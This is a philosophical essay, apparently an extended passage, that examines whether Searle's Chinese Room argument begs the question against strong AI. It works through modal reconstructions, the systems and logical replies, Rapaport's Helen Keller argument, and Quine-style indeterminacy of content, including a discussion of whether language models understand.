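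If Harnad is right that all content is conscious, first-person knowledge can supply the missing test. His view needn't beg the question, because someone can believe it without first rejecting computationalism, perhaps because they can't make sense of a thought that there is nothing it is like to have. A computationalist can even accept it and think that running the right program produces conscious understanding in whoever runs it. Against someone who holds both views, the operator's report is a fair test, and strong AI fails it. But Wakefield's essentialist doesn't have to accept that all content is conscious, and what happens in the room gives him no reason to.

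People's good record of reporting which languages they know comes from cases in which what they say agrees with what they can do. Searle's defenders might prefer to appeal to that record, but we can't use it to decide which to believe about the operator.

The operator's report that he doesn't understand Chinese still has some value, because everything he does apart from following the rules is consistent with it. Together, his report and behavior make it hard to say that *he* understands. They are much weaker evidence that nobody does, since Block and Cole would expect the same report and behavior from a man who was running someone else's mind.

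This puts Wakefield in an awkward position. A computationalist who accepts Block's reply can agree with everything the operator says about himself. But if Wakefield is right that Searle's argument survives Block's reply, computationalists can't rely on that reply. They would have to say that the Chinese thoughts belong to the operator, who sincerely denies having them, and first-person knowledge is stronger evidence against that claim than against any other in the dispute.

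## Which premise, if any, assumes the conclusion

Critics who accuse Searle of begging the question have different premises in mind, and sometimes different versions of his argument. One way to test a premise is to ask whether someone undecided about strong AI could have a reason to accept it.

### "I could run the program without understanding Chinese"

An undecided reader can accept the first premise of the narrow argument, which only describes the strong AI view. Wakefield objects to the second premise, that Searle could run the right program without coming to understand Chinese.

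Her experience with foreign languages gives her some reason to accept this premise too. But people sometimes gain understanding by following rules. Damper (2004), in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child. The more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He admits that his case differs from the operator's, since he had a teacher encouraging him to understand, while the operator doesn't even know he is answering questions. Searle could add that the young Damper already knew what numbers were. Still, the example is a reason to be less than certain about the operator.

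If a reader accepts the premise only because she thinks handling symbols could never amount to understanding, she has already rejected strong AI, and the story of the room gives her no new reason to do so. On the subjective account of begging the question, the narrow argument therefore begs the question when some people use it but not when others do. On the objective account, the charge holds only because Searle claims to have refuted strong AI, not just to have made it less likely.

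The word "could" makes the premise harder to support than it looks. Strong AI covers every possible system, so if it is true, nobody could run the right program without understanding Chinese. Someone who hasn't done the arithmetic might say that 391 could be prime, meaning that they can't rule it out, but 391 is 17 times 23, so it couldn't have been prime. Similarly, our reader can't rule out that Searle would run the program and understand nothing. The premise is that this is really possible, and being able to picture it doesn't show that it is.

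### "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics"

Searle expected everybody to accept two premises of his 1984 argument, but whether an undecided reader should accept them depends on how she interprets them.

The premise that programs are formal is harmless if it means that programmers specify them by the shapes of symbols, but much more controversial if it means that a *running* program has only formal properties. David Chalmers parodied the step from the first reading to the second in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is silly because a cook who follows a recipe does make a cake, even though the written recipe cannot produce one by itself.

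Searle has a good answer to Chalmers's recipe parody, that the cook also needs flour and butter. Following the recipe with sand won't make a cake, and Searle thinks running a program on beer cans is like baking with sand. The parody shows that it matters whether a program is running, but it doesn't establish strong AI's further claim that the material running it doesn't matter.

The premise "Minds have mental contents" seems safe to accept, but in 1992 Searle made the stronger claim that minds have "intrinsic" content. This means roughly that a thought, unlike a word on a shopping list, is about something without anybody interpreting it. Dennett denies that any content is like this. He thinks we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because it helps us predict what they will do. The undecided reader would have to think about that dispute before accepting the stronger premise,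 but she could side with Searle without having rejected strong AI.

The remaining premise is that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The philosopher Tim Crane says that Searle begs the question "by (in effect) just denying the central thesis of AI", which is that thinking is formal symbol manipulation. Crane rejects that thesis too. He agrees that neither the operator nor the room alone can understand Chinese, though he thinks that meaning "might begin to get a foothold" if the outside world had some effect on the room. But he objects that Searle gives defenders of strong AI no reason to change their minds.

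Whether Crane is right depends on how Searle supports the premise. In 1992 Searle called it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. This combines two claims that need different support. Being square is not the same as having four sides, but it is sufficient for it. Similarly, a computationalist can agree that "syntax" and "semantics" mean different things and still think that the right syntax guarantees semantics. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, says that asserting the sufficiency claim as a logical truth would "beg the very question at issue", and he and Crane are right to object to that way of supporting the premise.

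Searle can defend the premise better by appealing to logic, which gives it some support. When logicians invent an artificial language, they list its symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and then have to say separately what the symbols stand for. An undecided reader can accept this without having any opinion about computers. But the states of a running computer cause other states, unlike a logician's symbols on a page, and many philosophers think that meaning depends on causes. So this reason is independent of Searle's conclusion, but it supports a weaker premise than he needs. If he relies on the story of the room for the rest, the 1984 argument has the same weakness as the narrow one.

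### The argument in five modal steps

In 2006 Damper, a computer scientist at Southampton, reconstructed Searle's argument as a modal reductio in five steps. A reductio refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it, and a modal argument relies on claims about what is possible or necessary. Damper used a pattern that the philosopher Roy Sorensen had described in 1992 for thought experiments that try to show that a theory rules out something possible.

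*Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments* gives Sorensen's pattern in symbols and also uses the Chinese Room to illustrate it. In the symbols, □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Applied to the room, the steps come out roughly like this:

| Symbols | In words |
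|---|---|
| 1. S | Strong AI is true. |
| 2. S → □I | If strong AI is true, then necessarily whatever runs the right program understands Chinese. |
| 3. (I ∧ C) □→ W | If whatever runs the program understood Chinese, and Searle ran it in the room, then Searle would understand Chinese just from running it. |
| 4. ¬◇W | Searle could not possibly understand Chinese just from running the program. |
| 5. ◇C | Searle could run the program in the room. |

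These five statements can't all be true. If strong AI is true, then anything that runs the program, in any possible situation, understands Chinese. Searle could run it in the room, so he would understand Chinese there, but according to step 4 this is impossible. Searle concludes that strong AI is false, but his opponents can reject one of the other steps instead.

Some critics reject step 5. Hofstadter complained in 1980 that no human could do the work at the speed required, so Searle is inviting readers to identify with a non-human that he "lightly passes off as a human". But if strong AI covers every possible system, as step 2 says, it also covers a Searle with superhuman speed and memory.

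Step 4 is much harder to defend. In the narrow argument, Searle says only that he *could* run the program without coming to understand Chinese, which allows that he might come to understand it in other circumstances. Step 4 is the stronger claim that he could never come to understand it by running the program. An undecided reader may well find it surprising that someone could understand Chinese by running a program, but she would have to be sure that strong AI is false to call it impossible.

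Searle could try to repair the argument by adding his ignorance to step 5, which would become the claim that he could run the program *and understand no Chinese*. Strong AI would then imply that he both does and doesn't understand Chinese in this situation, which everybody agrees is impossible. But step 5 would now be the same claim as the second premise of the narrow argument, and it would need the same support. Putting the argument into symbols makes the disputed claim easier to find but gives no new reason to believe it.

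### Could meaning emerge from syntax?

Shaffer sets the argument out differently. His first six lines tell the story of a man who knows English but no Chinese, and who follows English instructions for matching Chinese strings so well that he behaves just like a competent speaker. His argument then goes:

7. If all this is possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.
8. All this is possible.
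9. Therefore syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Shaffer objects to line 7. He says the story by itself could establish at most that *this man* lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach the general conclusion, Searle needs to add that if this man lacks them, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer calls this a very strong claim about what is possible, and says Searle has given no substantive argument for it.

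Shaffer also offers a counterexample based on emergence. A property is emergent, roughly, if a system has it and its parts don't, as a glass of water is liquid and a single molecule isn't. He imagines a world like ours in which a law of nature makes meaning emerge from any system of syntax that is rich enough, and he adds that this may be the actual world. In that world, the man might fail to understand Chinese because his rule book wasn't rich enough, while someone with a richer book would understand it. Syntax would then be sufficient for meaning even though the man understood nothing.

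Searle can easily answer part of this because he lets his opponents choose the program. If they choose one that is rich enough, he will claim that he could run that one too without understanding Chinese. In Shaffer's world he would be wrong, but Shaffer then needs to rely on the law of nature rather than the man's ignorance.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replies that Shaffer misinterprets the modal scope of a major premise, and that Searle's argument doesn't contain the error Shaffer finds in it. Scope is a matter of how much of a sentence a word like "necessarily" applies to. For example, a lottery ticket doesn't necessarily win, but this is very different from saying that it necessarily doesn't win. If P stands for "someone runs the program" and U for "that person thereby understands Chinese", then "syntax is not sufficient" could mean either of these:

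- Running the program doesn't necessarily bring understanding: ¬□(P → U).
- Running the program necessarily fails to bring understanding: □(P → ¬U).

Shaffer's imagined world is a counterexample to the second claim, since some people in it do understand Chinese because they run a program. But Searle needs only the first claim to refute the view that having a mind is just running the right program. The first claim could be true even if Shaffer's world is possible, provided that in another possible world, without the extra law, someone runs the same program and understands nothing. Searle's 1992 wording also fits the first claim better, because he wrote that a program's syntax "does not by itself guarantee" mental contents. In Shaffer's world, syntax arguably guarantees them only in combination with the extra law.

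Shaffer accepts that strong AI is less "deflationary" than it looks if it depends on emergence. Someone who defends it this way has to give up the claim that having a mind is nothing more than running a program. But she can still say that, under our laws of nature, a computer that ran the right program would understand Chinese, and most people who build computers would be happy with that. To refute this more modest view, Searle has to show that under those same laws he would run the program without understanding Chinese, not just describe a world in which this happens. The argument gives an undecided reader no reason to be sure of that.

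Shaffer is also a little too confident. He argues that his world is possible because nothing about it is contradictory, but someone who hasn't tried dividing 391 by 17 will also see nothing contradictory in 391 being prime. If Searle were right that syntax could never produce meaning, a law that made it do so would be impossible, however easy it was to write down.

### Copeland's "logical reply"

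Jack Copeland, one of Searle's critics, agreed with him in 2002 that the systems reply begs the question by just assuming that the system understands Chinese. He offered what he called the "logical reply" in its place. Copeland argues that even if the operator, whom he calls Clerk, doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the room as a whole doesn't. We might as well infer, he says, that Clerk's organisation has no taxable assets in Japan because Clerk has none. Copeland stresses that this is "a point about entailment" and that he makes no claim about whether the room understands Chinese.

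Damper is unimpressed by the comparison, because the law creates organisations so that they can own things on people's behalf, and the room is nothing like that. But Copeland needs only one example to show that this kind of inference can go wrong, even if it doesn't always. A wall can weigh more than three kilograms even if none of its bricks does, but if no brick is made of cheese, the wall isn't either. Copeland leaves open whether understanding is more like weight or more like being made of cheese. The comparison therefore shows that Searle has to give a reason for his inference, but it doesn't show that his conclusion is false.

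Copeland had already attacked the principle that if Searle can't do something, no part of him can. In 1993 he told a story about fanatical AI researchers who take over part of a man's brain and use it to solve tensor equations without his knowledge. The man can't solve tensor equations, but part of him does. Damper dismisses the story as "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". But the story only has to be possible, because Copeland is using it to show that the principle isn't true in every possible case. Searle's own story is also hardly more plausible.

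Damper also says Copeland's reply is nothing new. If the systems reply is only that understanding *could* belong to the system, it already includes the logical reply. He is probably right, and many people who give the systems reply may have meant only that. But the difference between "could" and "does" matters to the charge of begging the question, whatever we call the two replies.

Shaffer argues that two versions of the systems reply beg the question. In one, the functionalist says the man in the room knows Chinese in some important sense. In the other, she says the room knows it and the man doesn't. Shaffer objects that the functionalist's only ground in both cases is that the symbol-handling has the same structure as a Chinese speaker's, and whether this is enough for understanding is what the argument was supposed to be about.

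This is right if the functionalist is trying to prove that there is understanding in the room. It is less clear if she is only explaining why Searle hasn't convinced her. Suppose a man sees nobody in the kitchen and concludes that the house is empty. His wife can reply that someone may be upstairs without any evidence that someone is. She would beg the question only if she asserted that someone was upstairs and used this to prove that the house wasn't empty. Similarly, a functionalist who claims that there is understanding in the room, not just that there may be, needs some reason to think that symbol-handling can be enough.

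### Helen Keller and the Chinese room

In 2006 William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, argued that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, had escaped from a Chinese room. Her teacher spelled words into her hand, but they meant nothing to her until she felt water running over one hand while her teacher spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other.

Rapaport (2010) argues in *Yes, She Was!* that nobody has direct access to water itself, but only to something inside them that represents it. Some of Keller's neurons fired for the word and others for the water, so a connection between two groups of neurons in her brain linked the word with its meaning. Rapaport defines syntax as the study of relations among the members of a single set of signs, and by this definition the connection is syntactic. A computer that stored both words and camera images could have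 the same kind of connection.

Rapaport also gives an argument about how understanding starts. We understand one set of signs in terms of another, which we must already understand, perhaps in terms of a third. This can't go on for ever, so there must be some signs that we understand only through their relations to one another. He calls this syntactic understanding and thinks all other understanding depends on it.

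The philosopher Jason Ford objected that the operator, unlike Keller, never gets to connect the Chinese symbols with his experiences. He accused Rapaport of assuming what he needed to prove, that symbols produced by sensors somehow acquire meaning automatically. Rapaport answered, "I don't think I assume it; I think I argue for it." In his view, symbols get their meaning by being associated with other symbols. He then made a similar complaint about Searle, calling his account of causal powers circular or empty. Searle says that only things with the right causal powers can have meaningful experiences, but he describes these as the powers that produce perception, understanding and so on.

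Rapaport has a good defence against the charge that he begs the question. He supports his claim that we have no direct access to the world with arguments like the traditional ones from illusion, and an undecided reader could judge these without having any view about computers. She could also agree that we can't go on for ever understanding one thing in terms of another. But she might think, as Ford does, that the process ends with experiences that already mean something to us. Rapaport's argument shows that the process has to end somewhere, but not that it ends with syntax.

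One of Rapaport's own examples shows the difficulty. He says we could find out that "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms without thinking about their meaning, by noticing that we can always swap one for the other. The operator could find out the same thing about two Chinese expressions without knowing that either had anything to do with the law.

Rapaport wants the operator to receive pictures and other sensory input along with the text, and doesn't claim that reading alone could teach him all about hamburgers. This is a version of the robot reply, the proposal that a computer could understand language if it had a body with cameras and limbs. Searle answered this proposal in 1980 by saying that signals from a camera would only give the operator more symbols he didn't understand. Rapaport thinks that people are in the same position, since our brains receive only nerve signals from our eyes,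 and yet we understand things. But Searle can agree that nerve signals are enough for understanding in a brain and still doubt that the corresponding symbols would be enough in a computer.

### Who has to prove what

Searle has the burden of proof in every version of his argument because he makes a very strong claim, that no program could ever be enough for understanding. He begs the question if he supports this claim by calling the premise about syntax a logical truth, or by declaring that he couldn't possibly understand Chinese from running a program. If he relies instead on people's experience of following rules they don't understand, he avoids begging the question but has only weak evidence for a claim about every possible program.

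Defenders of strong AI who say that a computer understands Chinese, or would if it ran the right program, also need to argue for that claim. Pointing out a gap in Searle's argument doesn't show that they are right, and those who simply insist that the system understands beg the question as much as he does. Rapaport accepts that he has to defend the claim, and his arguments don't assume his conclusion, but they don't establish it. Copeland claims only that Searle's inference is invalid, so he doesn't have to show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

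An undecided reader can therefore remain undecided. Searle might still persuade her if he found a reason, independent of her judgement about the man in the room, to think that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics.

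## Whether the argument can be rebuilt without the intuition

In the second half of his 2003 paper, Wakefield gives a reason to doubt computationalism that doesn't depend on whether the operator understands Chinese. He reinterprets the Chinese Room argument as an indeterminacy argument, which holds that facts about computation don't settle what a thought is about. If he is right, computationalism can't explain the ordinary distinction between meaning something by a symbol and merely handling it.

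A typist who copies out a letter in Hungarian, a language he doesn't know, makes the same marks as the woman who wrote it, but only she was telling her sister about a wedding. A theory of content should explain this difference. It can't just appeal to the fact that she had the wedding in mind, because it is supposed to explain what it is to have something in mind. A computationalist can point out that the two ran different programs, since the typist couldn't have answered the sister's reply. But the computationalist can't say this about the operator in the Chinese Room, who runs the program that supposedly gives a Chinese speaker her thoughts. We can describe everything the operator does with the symbols without mentioning what any of them means.

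A determined computationalist will answer that the operator has Chinese thoughts anyway. But then something must make them thoughts about hamburgers. If the steps of the program fit equally well with their being about something else, the steps alone can't be what makes them about hamburgers. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If computationalism is true, the facts about what a thinker computes settle what her thoughts are about.
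2. Those facts are consistent with several incompatible accounts of what her thoughts are about.
3. There is a fact about what her thoughts are about.
4. Therefore computationalism is false.

The rebuilt argument applies to an ordinary Chinese speaker reading a menu as well as to the operator in the room. The essentialist reply doesn't answer it, because that reply protects computationalism only from intuitions about unusual cases, and the speaker's thoughts about dumplings are a standard case of mental content.

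Wakefield admits that the third premise is arguable, though he finds it plausible. He assumes that thought content is *interestingly* determinate, which leaves room for some vagueness. A man who thinks there is a tree in his garden may never have decided whether a large shrub would count as one. The assumption requires only that he is thinking about his garden and not about the number nine. Wakefield concludes only that the prospects of computationalism and strong AI depend on answering the objection, and that it isn't yet clear how anyone could.

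### One device, two readings

Suppose an engineer finds an unlabelled device with two input wires and one output wire. The output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. She has to decide which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0 before she can say what the device computes.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
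| low | high | low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| high | low | low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| high | high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

If high is 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the device computes AND. If high is 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, and the device computes OR. She can't determine which function it computes by testing it for longer, because the table already covers everything it does, or by opening the case, because the transistors work in the same way on either reading.

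A computationalist could say that all the device computes is a high voltage from two high voltages and a low one from anything else, so it computes neither AND nor OR. That may be true, but it doesn't help him explain content, because AND and OR are different things to say about the world and he has agreed that the device's workings don't favour either.

Even if we settle on AND, we don't yet know what the ones and zeros stand for. A bank could use the device to open a vault only when both managers have turned their keys. A gardener could use an identical one to open a greenhouse vent only when the air is both hot and humid. The device works the same way in both places, so how it works can't determine whether a signal is about keys or humidity.

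Swapping the labels doesn't always produce a rival reading. If a device's output is high whenever at least two of its three inputs are high, it takes a majority vote whichever voltage we call 1. So Wakefield needs a reason to think that rival readings exist for programs as complicated as one that speaks Chinese.

### Does a machine compute anything without an interpreter?

In the 1990s Searle drew a much stronger conclusion from examples like these. He argued that computation exists only relative to someone who interprets a physical process as computing, so a scientific theory couldn't reduce minds to computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed that even the molecules in a wall could count as running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in their movements matches the program's formal structure. Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland replied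 that if a computer's input had been different, it would have behaved differently in the ways its program specifies, and that we can't say this about the wall.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) side with Searle in this debate. Their opponents hold that computation is a real property of a mechanism and depends on how its parts affect one another. Bishop and Nasuto call this an important advance but say that an interpreter still has to choose which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends, and which states correspond to which symbols. The physical facts alone, they argue, don't settle these choices. The engineer, for example, would have to decide how many volts count as "high" and whether the power supply is part of her device.

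Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, distinguish a machine's own organisation from how people interpret it. They accept that calling a voltage "1" is a convention and that engineers decide where "high" begins. But once engineers have decided, whether that voltage opens a gate and drives the next transistor depends on the transistor. "The labelling does not make the gate switch," they write. They also accept that someone could read a single recorded run of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as a list of share prices. But a working mechanism also has a range of ways it would respond to interventions, and these stay the same whatever anyone calls them.

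Ma and Kanai have the stronger argument here. An anatomist has to decide where the heart ends and the arteries begin, but her decision doesn't make the heart pump. Computation can be as objective as the heart's pumping, even if describing it involves choices.

But this doesn't rescue computationalism about content. Ma and Kanai are concerned with consciousness, and they require any computational property that matters to it to stay the same under relabelling that preserves the system's structure. Being an AND gate doesn't meet this requirement, because swapping "high" and "low" turns AND into OR. Only the pattern common to both readings stays the same, so the more carefully we separate what belongs to the machine from what belongs to the interpreter, the less content seems to be left in the machine. Wakefield therefore doesn't need Searle's claim about walls, because his argument works even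 if there is a fact about what every machine computes.

### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

A program that can hold a conversation in Chinese has a far more intricate structure than a device with two inputs. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known reason to doubt that this added structure would rule out rival readings.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating the language of a people whom no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a native says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, he asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and sees whether the native agrees. He also has to guess which of the native's words mean yes and no. One way is to repeat the native's remarks to him and see which word he answers with, because people usually agree with what they have just said.

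Suppose the native agrees to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations in which an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?" The linguist still can't be sure that the word means "rabbit", because whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit. Pointing at the ears, then at the tail, and asking whether this is the same gavagai wouldn't settle the question, because he would have to translate "the same", and the native expression might mean "part of the same animal as". By adjusting his translation of other words, he can keep either account of "gavagai". Quine concluded that different translations could fit everything the native would ever say or do, and that no further fact made one of them right.

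Someone interpreting the program in the Chinese Room has even less to go on than Quine's linguist, who can see the rabbits. The rule book contains only rules for exchanging characters. We can take the character for "rabbit" to be about undetached rabbit parts, and adjust our reading of the other characters to match, without changing any of the rules.

For example, suppose a program prints "3 + 4 = 7". Someone could read each numeral as two raised to that power, so that "3" stands for 8, "4" for 16 and "7" for 128, and read the plus sign as "times". The line then means that 8 times 16 is 128, which is also true, as is every other correct sum read this way. If the program goes on to print "7 is odd", the reader can take "odd" to mean "an odd power of two". As the program prints more, the reader has to reinterpret more words, but never has to change the program.

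### Dan's symbols and the ant's

Rodych (2003), in *Searle freed of every flaw*, argues from two programs, whereas Wakefield argues from two readings of one program. Searle runs one program, and a man called Dan runs another with exactly the same structure but with different-looking symbols that mean nothing to anybody. Since Searle and Dan do exactly the same thing with different symbols, neither can know whether his symbols are meaningful. Rodych thinks strong AI presupposes that Searle would find this out, and concludes that strong AI is false.

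Rodych assumes for the sake of argument that no set of symbols can be interpreted in two ways that would each make its rules a program for understanding a language. Wakefield's argument depends on denying this, so Rodych's argument could succeed even if nobody could find a second interpretation of the Chinese program.

But Rodych's argument is weaker in other ways. It is about what Searle could know, so an essentialist can reply that Searle has Chinese thoughts without knowing it. A defender of strong AI also has no reason to grant that Dan's symbols mean nothing. According to strong AI, the shapes of the symbols don't matter, so if Searle's program produces thoughts about hamburgers, Dan's does too. Someone who says Dan's symbols are meaningless because nobody has ever used them is already assuming that running a program isn't enough to give symbols meaning.

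In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) uses a similar pair to argue that language models don't understand anything. He treats a language as a matching between concepts and words, with one word for each concept. People learn the concepts, the words, the matching between them, and how likely each word is to come next in a given context. A language model starts with the words and learns only the probabilities.

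Nissani then imagines two communities, such as people and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. The ants have as many concepts as the people do, and their words follow one another with practically the same probabilities. Since any sound or mark can stand for any concept, we can suppose that the ants also use the same words. If a model is trained on the people's texts, nothing in its training determines whether a given word stands for one of the people's concepts or one of the ants'. Nissani infers that the model's words aren't connected to any concepts, and that it therefore doesn't understand them.

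He justifies the coincidence with the slogan "what exists, is possible". People's word probabilities exist, so it must be possible for another community to have the same ones. This is too quick. People whistle tunes, so whistling a tune is possible, but it doesn't follow that a kettle could do it. If one of the ants' words always came between their words for "six" and "eight" and turned up in all the right sums, it would be hard to maintain that they lacked the concept of seven. Perhaps no community could match all our probabilities without sharing a good many of our concepts. (Nissani also leaves out synonyms and words with several meanings, though he doubts that they make a difference.)

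Even if the ants are possible, it may not matter that the model can't identify which community its words come from. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he got the word from people who could. A model's texts likewise come from people, not ants. That may not be enough to give its words a meaning, but Nissani would have to argue this separately.

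### What code-breakers can rule out

In 1986, the AI researcher John McCarthy replied to Searle's claim that the symbols could mean anything. Suppose we pair the Chinese characters, in their standard order, with English words in alphabetical order. Using this list to "translate" a Chinese conversation would produce a jumble that followed no rules anyone could state briefly. McCarthy pointed out that code-breaking depends on wrong solutions producing this kind of jumble. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has only one solution once the message is about 20 letters long. Code-breakers can easily tell when they have found that solution, because it also works on further messages.

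This is a good answer to anyone who says that the operator's symbols could mean just anything, because a longer text eliminates arbitrary readings. It doesn't eliminate readings that preserve the text's whole structure, and the rival readings in an indeterminacy argument are of this kind. The person who reads sums as products follows a simple rule that works on the next thousand sums as well as on the first. The engineer who reads high as 0 will never meet an input that shows she is wrong. Reading a word as "rabbit parts" fits further conversations as well as reading it as "rabbit" does.

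McCarthy could answer that the right reading is the simplest one, and "rabbit" is simpler than "undetached part of a rabbit". David Lewis made a similar argument in the 1980s, holding that some things are more natural than others and that words refer to the more natural ones unless something in their use prevents it. This could save much of computationalism, since a computer made of beer cans would then have thoughts about whatever best and most simply fitted its program. But it doesn't help with the AND/OR device, because AND is no simpler than OR.

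Finding out what a message means is also different from giving it a meaning. When British code-breakers read a German submarine's weather report, they were right to prefer a simple solution to a complicated one, because they knew the sender had meant something and was unlikely to have meant anything bizarre. But the message was about the weather before anyone deciphered it. A computationalist has to say that a reading of a program's symbols is correct because it is the simplest, not merely that simplicity is a clue to what the symbols mean. This is a substantial claim about meaning, and McCarthy's examples don't support it.

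Code-breakers also rely on knowledge from outside the text. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, in 1952 partly by guessing that certain words were the names of towns in Crete, and he succeeded because the language turned out to be Greek. McCarthy seems to have recognised that such knowledge is important. He wrote that when someone learns a language without a teacher or a dictionary, the language *together with behaviour* has a practically unique interpretation. The operator in Searle's room sees the language but none of the behaviour.

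### Links to the world

The obvious way to tell the vault's device from the greenhouse's is to follow the wires, which lead to two locks in the vault and to a thermometer and a humidity gauge in the greenhouse. Many philosophers think that thoughts get their content from similar connections. A state of a brain or a computer is about kiwis, roughly, if the presence of kiwis causes it in the right way. Such a link doesn't seem to need an interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is still of him even if everyone who sees it takes him for somebody else.

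On other theories, what a state is about depends only on its links to other states in the system. A state is about kiwis, for example, because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless". These theories don't answer Wakefield, because those states are open to rival interpretations too.

Links with the outside world do exclude many rival readings. But relying on them means giving up the claim that content depends on computation alone, as Fodor conceded in 1980. Causal links also probably aren't specific enough to exclude the rest. Whenever a rabbit causes a state in somebody's brain, an undetached part of a rabbit does too. The photograph of Turing is equally a photograph of the front of Turing, or of Turing on a certain afternoon, and the light that reached the film doesn't determine which description is right.

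In 1994 Fodor proposed a way to tell whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" by looking at which predicates a thinker will apply to the same thing. An ear can be an undetached rabbit part but not a rabbit, so if a thinker never applies both "gavagai" and "ear" to the same thing, that suggests that "gavagai" means "rabbit". Wakefield's *Fodor on Inscrutability* (2003) defends this proposal against two earlier critics but argues that it fails anyway. One objection is that Fodor assumes without justification that the predicates all apply to things of the same sort. If "gavagai" applies to lasting parts of rabbits, and the word we took for "ear" applies only to momentary stages of ears, the thinker still won't apply both to the same thing, even though "gavagai" doesn't mean "rabbit". Wakefield also finds problems with Fodor's use of "and" to resolve the ambiguity. The engineer's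 device suggests a reason to worry about this, because the symbol we read as "and" may itself have a rival reading.

Wakefield had already taken the point much further in his 2001 dissertation, *Do Unconscious Mental States Exist?* There he defends Searle's claim that Quine's argument defeats any account of content in terms of behaviour or the workings of neurons. He extends this claim to other third-person accounts, and even to accounts on which an unconscious state gets its content from its causal relations with conscious states. He thinks that conscious content is determinate by its nature, and that unconscious content is determinate only because of its link with conscious content.

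A computationalist can use this argument against Wakefield. If he is right, a complete description of a woman's neurons wouldn't settle what she is thinking about either. Yet she *is* thinking about dumplings, presumably because of what her brain is doing. So something can have determinate content that nobody can infer from a description of how it works, and a computer might be another example. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses indeterminacy to argue that brains can think and computers can't. It helps computationalism less as a theory of what content *is*, because the computationalist has given up deriving content from computation and can't explain why the two would go together.

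### Are people's thoughts any more determinate?

Quine would have rejected Wakefield's third premise. He held that indeterminacy affects people as well as programs and "begins at home", so there is no fact about whether even our own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their undetached parts. If he is right, a program's failure to determine what a word refers to is no objection to computationalism, because nothing determines it for people either.

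This is more radical than saying we can't be certain what other people mean. Herbert Simon and S. A. Eisenstadt, who defended strong AI as an empirical claim in 2002, cited Quine to argue that we are always somewhat uncertain when we credit people with understanding. But a detective can be uncertain who took the silver even though somebody definitely did. Wakefield can accept any amount of uncertainty about what people are thinking, as long as they are thinking something in particular.

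In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (2010, first published in 1987), Searle traces Quine's conclusion that meaning is indeterminate to his behaviourism. Quine considers only the stimulation of people's nerve endings and the sounds they are then disposed to make, and leaves out any thoughts in between. Gregory explains in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection* that Searle believes meaning is determinate, and so treats the indeterminacy as a *reductio ad absurdum* of Quine's behaviourism. Searle knows that he means rabbits and not parts of rabbits, so a theory that can't distinguish the two must have left something out. Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, describes a related complaint by Searle and the philosopher Simon Blackburn that if there is no determinate meaning to know, nobody can have any special authority about what he himself means.

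This looks a lot like Searle's argument about the room. He again starts from something he claims to know about himself and uses it to reject a theory that implies otherwise. Wakefield's premise that thought content is determinate rests on the same kind of judgement. That premise seems true to nearly everyone, and hardly anyone has inferred it from a theory, so it is an intuition by the definition applied to Searle's verdict on the operator.

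Quine could borrow Wakefield's defence of computationalism. According to Searle, Quine wants to describe the objective reality left once we strip away the confusions in the everyday notion of meaning, and doesn't claim to capture all our intuitions about it. If a scientific theory of content may override the intuition that the operator has no Chinese thoughts, perhaps it may also override the intuition that our thoughts are determinate.

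Wakefield can reply that the two intuitions are about very different cases. Hardly anyone has met a man who runs a program for Chinese, but everybody has thoughts, and a theory of content has to start from them. A theory of water that implied that there was none in the Danube would no longer be about water. The reply is good but not decisive, because scientists have sometimes overturned judgements about ordinary cases too. Before 1905 nearly everyone assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein argued that there is no such fact until we specify a frame of reference. Physicists accepted this because his theory explained so much, and no theory of content has a comparable record.

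The premise doesn't beg the question against computationalists either. They can have reasons to accept it without first giving up their theory, and many do accept it. Fodor, for example, tried to find something that would make "rabbit" mean "rabbit", and he would have had no reason to look if he had thought that nothing was needed to give the word that meaning. An undecided reader can believe that she is thinking about rabbits before she has formed any opinion about computers, so Wakefield's version of the argument is much less open to the charge of begging the question than Searle's.

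The premise is harder to support than it looks, however. If someone asks her whether she means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, she will say "rabbits", but her answer is in English, and a follower of Quine can reinterpret it along with everything else she says. She would have used the same word whichever of the two she had been thinking about. She may feel that her thought is about rabbits, whatever words she uses, but then she is relying on how her thoughts seem to her, as the operator does when he reports that the symbols mean nothing to him.

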